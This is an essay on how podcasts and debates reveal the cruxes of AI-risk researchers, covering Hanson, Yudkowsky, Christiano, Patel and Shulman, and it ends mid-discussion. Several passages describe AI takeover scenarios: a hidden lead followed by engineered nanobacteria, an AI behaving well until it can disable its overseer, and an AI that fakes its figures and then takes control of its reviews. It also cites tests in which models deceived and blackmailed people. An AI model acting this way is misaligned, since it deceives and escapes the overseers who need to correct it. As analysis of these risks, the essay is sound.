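# Podcasts and live debates as evidence of what AI risk researchers disagree about

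## Cruxes, recordings and the written record before 2023

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how large those risks are, and about why. Some expect AI far beyond human ability to kill everyone by default, while others expect serious trouble that people will mostly have time to notice and correct. Before 2023 they argued mostly in blog posts, papers and long chat logs. Much of the argument has since moved to live debates and podcast interviews, which often last two to four hours. Listeners can learn from the recordings which beliefs a person's overall view depends on, because an interviewer or opponent can ask, and can ask again if the answer doesn't address the question.

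In June 2011, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, about whether one small team might build an AI in a basement that improves itself until it can take over the world. In the transcript reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson says this scenario requires many powerful, undiscovered improvements to the design of a mind. Yudkowsky answers that it may need only "one or two". Hanson asks whether a single insight could let a machine that knows almost nothing outcompete everyone else. Yudkowsky points to humans, whose brains can work out in hours the sort of thing that natural selection took millions of years to produce. By this point their disagreement has narrowed to how many big discoveries are left and how much difference each would make.

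A claim like that is a crux, meaning that if you changed your mind about it, you would also change your mind about the larger question. This sense of the word, and the term "double crux", come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien (2017) introduced the method to a wider audience in *Double crux*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong.

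CFAR's example of a double crux is a disagreement about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. One person supports uniforms, believes they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and would stop supporting them if that belief proved false. The other opposes uniforms, thinks the belief is false, and would support them if it proved true. The belief is a double crux because both people share it as a crux, so settling whether it is true would change at least one person's mind. Finding the double crux doesn't settle whether pupils should wear uniforms, but CFAR counts it as progress because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on and can look for evidence about it.

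People's views often don't rest on a single crux. CFAR allows for someone with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one doesn't overturn the view. In the handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien observes that people who argue to win also have a reason to hide their cruxes, for instance by listing the real one among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. This is a reason to expect a staged debate to reveal less than a friendly interview. Sabien also says that the technique has not been formally studied, so there is more reason to adopt its vocabulary than to expect that using it will help people agree.

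### The people and the terms

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, would by default be fatal. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, shares the worry but expects events to unfold more gradually. Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts for the first Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, studies how growth and power would change when AI can do the work of AI researchers. George Hotz, a programmer who became famous for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a driver-assistance company, debated Yudkowsky in August 2023. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the software Mathematica, discussed the subject as an outsider in a long conversation with Yudkowsky in 2024. Dwarkesh Patel hosted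 several of the longest interviews on his podcast.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It would be much less of a worry if good aims came automatically with intelligence. But under the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal. In 2008, Yudkowsky described human minds as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, so predicting that aliens will lack a sense of humour is a weak claim, however odd it sounds. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't settle which goals a given training method will produce.

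Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. In 2008, Yudkowsky wanted something very different, which was to understand intelligence deeply enough to design an AI whose values would provably survive a billion successive rewrites of its own code.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether gradually or suddenly. Foom is the extreme case, a very fast, local takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. "Fast" and "local" are separate claims. Hanson accepted that the whole world economy might one day grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than today, but he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind.

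### What Hanson and Yudkowsky had written by 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of their exchange in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. They agreed on a good deal, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that somebody should work on making it friendly. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, which is included in their book, they mainly disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%, which is not a huge gap for a debate that fills most of a 700-page book.

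Yudkowsky's argument starts from what he calls an optimization process, anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as natural selection or the human brain. Both produce better results over time while hardly changing themselves. Evolution produced cats without being redesigned by them, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that fully understood its own code would have no such fixed layer, so each gain in its design skill would go into the next round of design. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average and sustains itself at one or more. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to get almost nowhere or to go very far. A two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and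 about 10^19 in a century, and he saw no reason for the number of steps needed to fall within that fairly narrow range. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years.

Hanson replied with economic history. He imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Douglas Engelbart's team had come close to trying this in the 1960s. The team built the mouse and a working hypertext system, partly to get better at building such things, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights accumulated across a large community. He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would make it about a million times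 more effective, and guessed that taking over the world would require an improvement of over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky disputed that figure. He pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, and more after that.

On 7 December Hanson wrote that he thought the dispute came down to how powerful "architecture" is in AI and how quickly people can find insights into it. By architecture he meant the basic design of a mind, as opposed to its "content", the mass of facts and routines it has picked up. The next day Yudkowsky reported that on a walk he had just been asking himself nearly the same question, how much of the AI problem compresses into large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. This was the closest the written debate came to a double crux. But Hanson took the next passage in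 Yudkowsky's post, about the slowness and visible flaws of the human brain, as his answer, and thought it didn't answer the question. Yudkowsky replied that the passage had nothing to do with the question. On 11 December he published a list of his positions, explicitly without justifying them. He wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, but he did not say how many insights.

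A second crux, which got less space, was what would happen if no single AI pulled ahead. Yudkowsky thought that the AIs as a group could still easily agree to cut slow, unproductive humans out of the system. Hanson remarked that this seemed to be why Yudkowsky feared even a takeoff with many winners. Hanson himself thought that the AIs would need the same laws and property rights that protect humans to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those protections.

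Much of the disagreement stayed vague. Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on where architecture ended and content began, and in 2011 Hanson granted that much of what he called content might be architecture to Yudkowsky. Neither man offered an observation, short of the event itself, that would do much to settle the question. Most of what they said about the difficulty of alignment was assertion. Yudkowsky stated that testing could not guarantee that an AI had taken on the right values, while Hanson asked in a comment why one should assume that an AI not specially designed to be friendly would be purely selfish.

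### The written conversations of 2021 and 2022

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of typed conversations with Christiano, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and several others, and MIRI published them. By that time, neural networks trained on large amounts of data dominated the field. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they had scaled up and generalized earlier and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than the part of his case he was sure of.

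Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether human-level AI will be more like an innovation or more like the performance of a whole industry, and Christiano accepted this description. Christiano argued that most new inventions start out too poor to matter. By the time they do matter, many people are investing in them and progress has become steady, as with computers, aircraft and solar panels. He thought AI as Yudkowsky described it resembled nuclear weapons, which were the most extreme case he found plausible. Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism would not give you even 10% of its effect.

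Christiano and Yudkowsky used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best go players in 2016, as a test case. Working from an earlier pace of roughly 200 rating points a year, Christiano first estimated in the chat that DeepMind's go programs had arrived about five years ahead of trend. After corrections he settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five. AlphaGo was still not a crux for him, and his view of takeoff didn't change. He said that hardly anyone had been investing in go programs, so a large jump there didn't show what to expect in a field where companies invest billions. He asked several times for a prediction that would distinguish their views before the end, and grew openly frustrated when he didn't get one he could bet on. He preferred economic growth as a test, but this didn't work for Yudkowsky, who expects AI to have little effect on the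 economy until AI bypasses the economy altogether.

In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that his reasons for fearing misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. Yudkowsky wrote that he saw much of the threat as coming from AI growing too strong too fast for anyone to correct. Speed is therefore close to a crux for Yudkowsky's fear but has little bearing on Christiano's, so resolving their argument about takeoff would not settle their views on how dangerous AI is.

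Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about whether an AI that can solve very hard scientific problems must also pursue goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky held that the danger comes from the skill of finding plans that work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, commented on the discussion and tried to establish how capable an AI would have to be before it was bound to run away. Yudkowsky was confident about any AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and less and less sure below that. This kind of answer is hard to test, because no AI short of the level he named could count as evidence against it.

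In another typed exchange, in December 2022, Christiano defended a version of prosaic alignment to Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. In Christiano's scheme, one AI proposes plans while another, trained on the same data, helps people judge them. He thought researchers could study the main failures in the laboratory before they became dangerous. Alfour expected AI systems to keep part of their thinking in notes and tools outside the network, where methods for reading the network's internals would miss it. Christiano conceded that this could happen in principle. He also wrote that he believed companies would slow down if they saw an AI behave well until it was clever enough to disable its overseer, and then do so without any clumsy earlier attempts. Alfour doubted that they would find a laboratory result compelling.

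### Three questions for a recording

With this much already written down, a podcast might easily repeat it. Three questions help to tell whether a podcast did more: whether a speaker named a belief that would change their view if it proved false, whether the other side agreed that the belief mattered, and whether anyone had plainly written it down before.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky named a crux for his belief in foom. He told the audience that foom "does go out the window" if nobody can build a mind better or faster than the human brain, or find any quicker way of generating content. This wasn't a crux for Hanson, who already granted that machines would be fast and that growth might speed up. He went straight back to asking why one basement project should beat all the others.

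The exchange about "one or two" insights does better on the second question, since both speakers treated the number and power of insights as decisive. It does worse on the third, since Hanson had put the question in writing in 2008. The spoken exchange added a figure, given under pressure, that is easy to misread. A few minutes earlier, Yudkowsky had guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence well enough to build it. The "one or two" were the insights needed to make such a mind dominant, and a listener has to notice the difference while the debate moves on.

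The third question needs care because something can be written down without being widely read. One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* had spent at least 20 hours reading the more than 50 posts of the original debate, and wondered whether 90 minutes of talk about something so unintuitive was any use. The vote that evening gives a partial answer. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards it was 32 and 33, so 20 fewer people took a side.

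## Interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023

In February 2023, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, invited Yudkowsky to talk about ChatGPT and what AI might mean for crypto. They never got to the crypto questions, because by then those seemed pointless to them. In a warning he recorded for listeners afterwards, Adams said he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but didn't know enough to do it. At the end of March, Yudkowsky talked for four hours with Dwarkesh Patel, who knew the arguments and had brought objections. Yudkowsky made much the same case both times, so most of the difference between the two recordings comes from the hosts.

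### Bankless and its follow-up

In *Full Transcript*, a corrected text that replaced some early versions full of errors, Yudkowsky starts by saying that ChatGPT itself poses zero danger. He then explains superintelligence by comparing it to the stock market. Hardly anyone can out-guess the price of Microsoft shares, because the price already reflects whatever they know. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity on every question, and its actions would be as hard to improve on as its estimates.

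Yudkowsky then described a catastrophe in which an AI in some laboratory becomes good enough to build the next AI, gains a huge technological lead and keeps quiet about it. It orders proteins by email and pays somebody to mix them, which produces tiny diamond-like bacteria that multiply using air and sunlight. A few days later, everyone dies in the same second. The AI could do this without hating people, simply because it had another use for their atoms. Yudkowsky compared the AI to a chess engine, whose moves you can't predict although you can predict that it will win.

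Yudkowsky expected an AI's goals to leave people out because, he said, nobody knows how to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world, let alone how to give it morals. His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it produced people who did not know what genes were until scientists found them, and who use condoms. He expected something similar or worse from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. He thought other researchers disagreed with him because people in every new field start out optimistic and learn pessimism from their failures. He would have been content with that if researchers had fifty years and unlimited retries, but he believed the first serious failure would kill everyone.

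Adams and Hoffman asked why an AI couldn't be kind, why good AIs couldn't fight the bad ones, and why countries couldn't agree to be careful. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build the good ones. He thought an agreement would be much harder than with nuclear weapons, because AI makes money right up to a danger point that nobody can calculate. Neither host asked whether training a network resembles natural selection, though Yudkowsky's argument depends on it. Hoffman paraphrased the evolution passage, and the conversation moved on to what goals an AI might have.

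Adams got a more precise answer about speed. When he asked whether people would see the disaster coming, Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people. His reason was the game of go, where programs went from matching professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. A lesser AI disaster that killed more than a million people would refute this prediction before any extinction.

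Adams also kept asking about hope. Yudkowsky told him that a good outcome "looks like me being wrong". He was on a sabbatical, burned out after twenty years, and had no winning strategy to offer. His readers already knew this. He had published a post about dying "with dignity" in 2022, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had criticised it for the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon. He also told Adams that he was now saying this to strangers because AI had become powerful enough, and visibly enough out of control, that people no longer dismissed him at once.

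Shortly afterwards Yudkowsky came back to answer listeners' questions. Adams asked why a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth and leave people alone. Yudkowsky agreed that it would need to care about people only a tiny bit to do so, but held that getting it to care a tiny bit is the same technical problem as getting it to care completely. The hosts didn't challenge this claim, which is far from obvious. Crude training might make an AI care about people a little but not much, and a commenter on LessWrong thought that this wasn't very unlikely. Hoffman relayed another question, whether an AI that learns from human writing would also pick up human values. Yudkowsky saw a "distant glimmer of hope" there, because such an AI would know a good deal about human values. But researchers would still have to find that knowledge inside the AI and make the AI use it in its plans.

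Then Adams asked why people couldn't get a very capable AI to solve alignment for them. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could do it if it wanted to, but that anyone who had made it want to would already have solved the problem. He also thought alignment was close to the worst task to choose, because the AI would have to understand computers, human psychology and hostile attackers, and people would have no good way to tell whether it was lying. He would sooner ask for help with something like nanotechnology, since a claim about the strength of sapphire is much easier to check. He had already argued in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) that people would be unable to check a powerful AI's outputs, and here he applied that argument to one particular plan. Adams moved on without saying whether he accepted the answer, so the interview doesn't show whether it was a crux for him too.

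### Patel and the evidence from evolution

Patel released his episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), on 6 April. He and Yudkowsky had recorded it the day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call to halt the training of more powerful AI. An interviewer chooses which point Yudkowsky must address first, which solves a problem he had complained about in the preamble to *AGI Ruin*. He wrote there that each reader has a different idea of which point that is, and that he had given up trying to please them all.

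Patel started by disputing the argument from evolution, which the Bankless hosts had not disputed. He granted that people use contraception and mostly ignore sperm banks, but said that most people still want and have children, and that there are billions of us. He thought humans had therefore stayed fairly close to what evolution selected for, and he took this as evidence for hope.

Yudkowsky replied that people haven't yet had the chance to stray very far. He imagined parents being offered healthier and cleverer children if the children's DNA were replaced with a different material carrying entirely rewritten information. He expected most people to accept once the offer stopped seeming weird, because they want children and don't care about copying their genes. Patel said he would accept but most people would refuse. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would accept, and that all the evidence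 for refusal came from people Patel was imagining.

Patel wanted to rely on what can be observed today. Yudkowsky replied that by that reasoning the calendar would never show 2024, since no earlier year had been 2024. The joke works against simple extrapolation, but it isn't evidence of what parents would choose. Both men were predicting how people would behave in a situation that nobody has faced. Late in the interview Patel suggested a poll, and Yudkowsky was tempted to post a 4,000-character question on Twitter before they agreed that their followers were too odd a sample. This was the closest they came to a test, and neither said that the result would change his mind about AI.

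In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to the Bankless interview, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) disputed the comparison itself. He argued that human values are less complex than Yudkowsky supposes and that deep learning can instil them. He held that evolution built the brain's reward system, while each person learns to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. If so, AI training resembles one person's learning over a lifetime, and the lesson is to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. A reader asked what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded them for bad actions. Yudkowsky had raised a different difficulty in his interview with Patel, that an AI trained on human approval can gain by manipulating the people who give it. Pope's remedy works only to the extent that people can recognise bad actions.

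### Whether AI can help with alignment

Patel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about this when they discussed alignment research. Patel argued that in most fields it is easier to check an answer than to come up with one, so people could ask an AI of roughly human ability for an alignment method, check it, and use it on the next AI.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was an exception, for two reasons. First, an AI might propose a method and correctly predict how a weak system built that way will behave. In his scenario, somebody then makes the system powerful enough to be dangerous and everyone dies, because the tests covered only the range in which failure was harmless. Second, people had been unable to work out in ten years whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest humans, so he thought nobody should expect to do better at judging an alien AI that might be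 lying.

Patel replied that the two men had never compared concrete proposals, with something like code to inspect. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help, since you can't tell from the code what a mind will do once it becomes much smarter.

About twenty minutes later, Patel asked him to go over it again, and this time Yudkowsky himself said the "crux" was whether anyone could show him a way to verify an alignment scheme from an alien that might be trying to deceive him. Patel suggested a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could state the theorem would be "99.99% of the way to the finish line", and that if the AI supplies the theorem as well, you have to trust its account of what the theorem means.

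Yudkowsky's statement of that crux answers the first of the three questions more clearly than anything else in either interview. It also answers the second well, because Patel's plan depends on verification too, which makes this close to a double crux. It answers the third less well, since *AGI Ruin* already contained the general claim, but Patel did get Yudkowsky to explain why code, proofs and successful tests wouldn't be enough.

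Yudkowsky and Patel didn't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky's ten years of argument with Christiano show that people struggle to judge abstract claims about future AI, but Patel could fairly say that a concrete method with experiments behind it might be easier to judge. Yudkowsky's point about tests is harder to answer, and Patel never fully answered it. The conversation moved instead to logical decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky helped invent. He used it as an example of an idea that could let a clever prisoner outwit its captors. Patel said he couldn't evaluate this.

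Patel then brought up Robert Oppenheimer, who was brilliant, had misgivings, and built the bomb as asked. Yudkowsky answered that Oppenheimer had few other options. He said that nobody can secretly design an atom bomb that destroys the world and gives its designer the moon, but that someone whose captors ask for a superintelligence might be able to do something like that. Patel doubted that Oppenheimer would have used such an option. Yudkowsky took this to mean that Oppenheimer was already aligned with humanity, in which case there was no problem left to solve. Patel said that they were going in circles.

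Yudkowsky did want AI to help make people smarter. He had written in *Time* that he would allow an exception for AI that works only on biology and hasn't learned from internet text, and he now told Patel that human enhancement was the reason. Patel hadn't realised how much Yudkowsky was relying on enhanced humans to finish the work on alignment. Yudkowsky didn't present the approach as safe, though, because he thought an AI that understood biology well enough to help would probably still kill you.

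### Patel's reasons for doubting doom

Patel tells listeners who want the crux to skip to 2:35:00 through 3:43:54, where he explains why he still thinks doom is unlikely. He says his reasons are independent and that any one of them, if true, would make doom much less likely.

Patel began with a general distrust of arguments from first principles that end in wild conclusions. He compared them to a theologian's argument that history has been so strange that the Rapture would be no stranger, which should convince nobody. Yudkowsky asked whether Patel believed that a world of things that copy themselves would eventually give way to a world of things that intelligent beings design. Patel did. Yudkowsky replied that Patel therefore already believed in an upheaval as large as the one he was objecting to, and that the same distrust would rule it out. Patel called this "a really good point", but noted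 that it left open how and when the change would happen. The concession doesn't weaken his position much, because a person can expect an enormous change without expecting it to kill everyone.

Patel then suggested that alignment might be easier than people think, given how little effort has gone into it and how much human thought the models have absorbed. Yudkowsky replied that you could train a model to recognise people who are kind and argue validly, filter its training data to favour them, and try to get the pleasant character the model plays to take control of whatever alien process lies underneath. If nobody pushed such a system too far, it might become a real ally. Patel found this compelling and asked why it didn't deserve even a 1% chance. Yudkowsky answered mostly with complaints about people. He said that this was his own fantasy from 2003, that he had never heard the companies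 propose it, and that extra money for alignment had not gone to the work he considered obvious. Patel moved on to his next reason without finding out whether Yudkowsky thought the method itself would fail or only that the companies would never try it properly.

Patel next argued that if AI improves steadily, there should be a period when it is about as capable as people, who could keep it in check as they do with clever humans. Yudkowsky accepted that this might last a year, but asked what anyone would do in that time to avoid dying the year after. Patel suggested that progress might slow just above human level, because the models learn from human text. Yudkowsky answered with an example from cryptography. The internet contains lists of hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from pieces of text, each followed by the original. Predicting the original from its hash takes far more computation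 than any person could manage, so a model can keep getting better at predicting text long after it passes human ability. "Okay, agreed," said Patel. He did change his mind on this point, although Yudkowsky allowed that models might still stall in practice for lack of such data.

Patel again asked for at least a 1% chance, this time that AI would help to enhance humans or solve alignment. Yudkowsky, who is usually reluctant to give numbers, put the chance that enhancement was technically feasible at possibly over 10%, if humanity looked in exactly the right direction. But he gave less than even odds that the world would shut down AI development, and less than even odds that it would have a sensible exit plan if it did. His answer marked a change since February, when he had told the Bankless hosts that any hope would come from a technical solution and that people who hoped for a political one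 had not understood the problem. He had since heard that people outside the technology industry were open to a halt. A large part of his pessimism, as he described it to Patel, is about what governments and companies will do, so somebody who trusts them more could accept his technical claims and still be much more hopeful.

The argument about what AIs will want took longest. Patel thought there was at least a 10% chance that a model trained on human text would be sympathetic to human motives. Yudkowsky challenged him to name a goal that an AI could best achieve by having people flourish. Patel suggested that it might keep us as we keep animals in a zoo, but quickly withdrew the idea. He did better with spruce trees, arguing that they are still here after hundreds of thousands of years of general intelligence in humans, though nobody designed us to care about them. Yudkowsky replied that spruces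 survive because some people happen to like them, and that choosing them as the example was like firing an arrow and drawing the target around it. He added that an AI with some vague wish to preserve humans might preserve them in a form nobody would want, perhaps living the same day over and over. Patel conceded that this was the better argument and tried again with dogs, which he said people might breed to be both friendly and very intelligent. Yudkowsky expected this to go badly wrong once the dogs were clever enough to mislead their breeders. He thought he might manage it himself with thousands of years and no ethics, because dogs have brains much like ours. Patel ended the discussion of the topic by saying they had now set out their intuitions.

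Patel's last reason came from the conversation itself. Yudkowsky was confident that the world would end but would predict almost nothing that would happen before then. Patel compared him to an economist who forecasts a depression that will destroy civilisation but can't name anything that will happen first. Yudkowsky replied that it is easier to predict an endpoint than the path to it, and that Darwin's theory explained a great deal after the fact but predicted much less in advance than Newton's did. Patel thought that Darwin at least had a developed theory, and that our understanding of intelligence was closer to the understanding of evolution held by Lucretius, the Roman poet whose verse contains a hint of natural selection.

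Yudkowsky answered mainly with a lottery analogy. Someone who says the odds of winning are 50–50, because you either win or you don't, has spread their uncertainty over two outcomes instead of over all the tickets. He said we should likewise spread our uncertainty over everything an AI might come to want, and very few of those things involve living people. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because it holds only if outcomes good for us are rare among the ones that training on human text can produce. Patel had already objected that we know what the training data look like, and they had not settled that point when they discussed spruces and dogs. They restated their positions and moved on to Yudkowsky's fiction.

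He did have one forecast. After a long search for something they disagreed about, he had given a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by only a factor of two, and it is evidence about the pace of progress, not about what goals AIs will have.

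### How listeners took it

The person who shared the Patel interview on the Effective Altruism Forum found it a more efficient way to learn Yudkowsky's views than his posts, and wanted to see him debate more knowledgeable opponents. On LessWrong there were complaints that he should have spent the time on a proper paper, with definitions and references that others could attack, and that it was hard to find new arguments in a transcript of ordinary speech. Another commenter liked the advice to think about which set of possibilities you are uncertain over. These reactions are compatible, because the four-hour interview adds few arguments to those in *AGI Ruin*, but readers can learn faster from it which arguments Yudkowsky relies on most and how he defends them.

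### The interviews of 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and another round of interviews followed. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's claim is that AI companies will end life on Earth if they succeed in building what they are trying to build. Yudkowsky told Chris Williamson, who hosts the popular podcast Modern Wisdom, that some people struggle with the idea that a machine could end up with preferences of its own. Patel had already taken it for granted that AIs would have drives and asked why those drives should be so bad for us, so an interview that persuades Williamson's audience may not resolve Patel's doubts. In *Foyle's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Foyle called the Williamson interview the best he had seen Yudkowsky explain the danger, with sharper analogies.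 Another reader asked which analogies were new.

By then, Yudkowsky and Soares also had more examples to cite. According to StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, a summary of their conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, they discussed the threatening behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models deceived and blackmailed people in simulated situations. These cases help address the sticking point Yudkowsky described to Williamson, because they make it easier to believe that a model can act against its users. They are weaker evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have.

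Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. They have a stake in the answer, because they run an AI company that critics say will help destroy the world. But Patel, who had no such stake, had arrived at nearly the same objection two and a half years earlier.

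## Interviews setting out the gradual-takeoff view

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world within a few years of starting to do much of the world's work, but through steady, visible improvement rather than a sudden leap by an obscure laboratory. He readily gives numerical forecasts, though he often adds that he made the numbers up. He explained his view to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in December 2021, and discussed it again with Patel for three hours in October 2023, in *Paul Christiano*. Between those interviews, Carl Shulman gave Patel the economic case for an intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs.

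People can hold this view without thinking that today's training methods are safe, or nearly safe. Christiano told Filan it wasn't clear to him that anyone had a long-term strategy for building aligned AI. People had ways to cope with the next few systems, he said, and they hoped that experience with those would show them how to handle later ones. He guessed that alignment failures would reduce humanity's potential by 10% or 20% on average. His case for prosaic alignment is that gradual progress gives researchers more chances to see things go wrong while they can still fix them.

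### Why Christiano doubts foom

Christiano told Filan that AI would probably take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that this takes a month. Christiano based his estimate on the cost of doing the same task with AI, which halves in roughly a year. That hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work, because running twice as many neural networks in self-driving cars adds almost nothing to output. Once AIs can do the work of researchers, doubling their number is more like doubling the workforce.

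When Filan asked about foom, Christiano objected to the speeds involved. He argued that if human researchers double the productivity of AI once a year, then AIs that first match those researchers would be like a second team, so the next doubling might take six months, not a week. AIs that good could also do many other jobs, so AI would already be among the world's most important industries. He pictured a $500 billion project at Google with everyone watching, rather than the basement project that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

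Filan then asked why it helps that everyone is watching. Christiano said he wasn't sure it changed how afraid he was. He expected governments to protect their own AI industries and rivals to steal what they could. The difference he cared about was that AIs would be doing most of the alignment research by then, if people could get them to do it well. This fits what he wrote to Yudkowsky in their 2021 debate, that his fear had little to do with takeoff speed.

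Filan also suggested that intelligence might have a simple core that somebody discovers one day. Christiano gave much the same answer as in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, that big jumps are rare where companies invest heavily. He thought an idea that helped as much as a computer ten times larger would be an exceptional find. He said he would be more sympathetic to foom if progress came through occasional big wins, perhaps by small groups, instead of many small and predictable gains. Hanson and Yudkowsky had never agreed on a test like that. So far Christiano looks right about the small groups, since the leading AI systems still come from a few very large companies.

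Gradual progress could also make people complacent. Christiano compared a misaligned AI to an employee who does plenty of useful work but cares only about performance reviews. If he fakes a week's figures, his manager starts judging him by the month, and the problem goes away. Fixes like this keep working until the AIs can take permanent control of the reviews, which nobody will have seen happen before. Filan asked why people would do something "so transparently silly". Christiano replied that it wouldn't look silly at the time, because the AIs would have a clean record and worried people would have nothing specific to ask for.

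Yudkowsky similarly told Patel that tests cover only the range in which failure is harmless. But Christiano wasn't persuaded that researchers would see no warning at all. He thought some misaligned AIs might fail in mundane ways, such as grabbing an island in the Caribbean, when a more patient AI would behave well and wait for a chance to take everything. He was less sure that people would recognise such a failure as a warning about something bigger.

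### The economic test

"Slow takeoff", the usual name for Christiano's view, is misleading. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. In 2018, Christiano instead defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

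To see how the test works, suppose AIs are perfect substitutes for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and human output stays fixed at 100. The table shows world output in the years around the first one-year doubling, which starts in year 0.

| AI output | Year −4 | Year −3 | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 101 | 104 | 111 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
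| Quadruples every year | 100 | 101 | 103 | 113 | 150 | 300 |

If AI output triples every year, world output goes from 101 to 200 in the four years before it first doubles in a single year. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output of 2% or 3% a year would make up the difference, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, world output grows by only half in the four years beforehand, so the takeoff is fast.

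Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, used the tripling case to answer *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could develop slowly and still have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. He thought the economic output of advanced AI was already more than tripling each year. He expected the real takeoff to be slower than this simple model implies, partly because people and AIs are more productive together than apart, and partly because computers take time to build. Still, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than 10% to anything like a sudden leap.

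One reader expected people to add very little once AIs could do most of a job. They called this a crux and said that slow takeoff would seem likely if they turned out to be wrong. This written statement of a crux is clearer than those in most of the recordings. Others dispute the use of economic growth as a stand-in for the speed of takeoff, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* does. The test also doesn't help resolve the disagreement with Yudkowsky, as the 2021 debate had shown.

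### Shulman's feedback loop

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman started from the history of computer chips. Over one long period, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the research workforce needed to sustain that progress grew 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power and about four of the workforce, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of the workforce. Shulman asked what would happen if the computers did the research, whereas some people cite these figures to show that progress is getting harder and will eventually stop.

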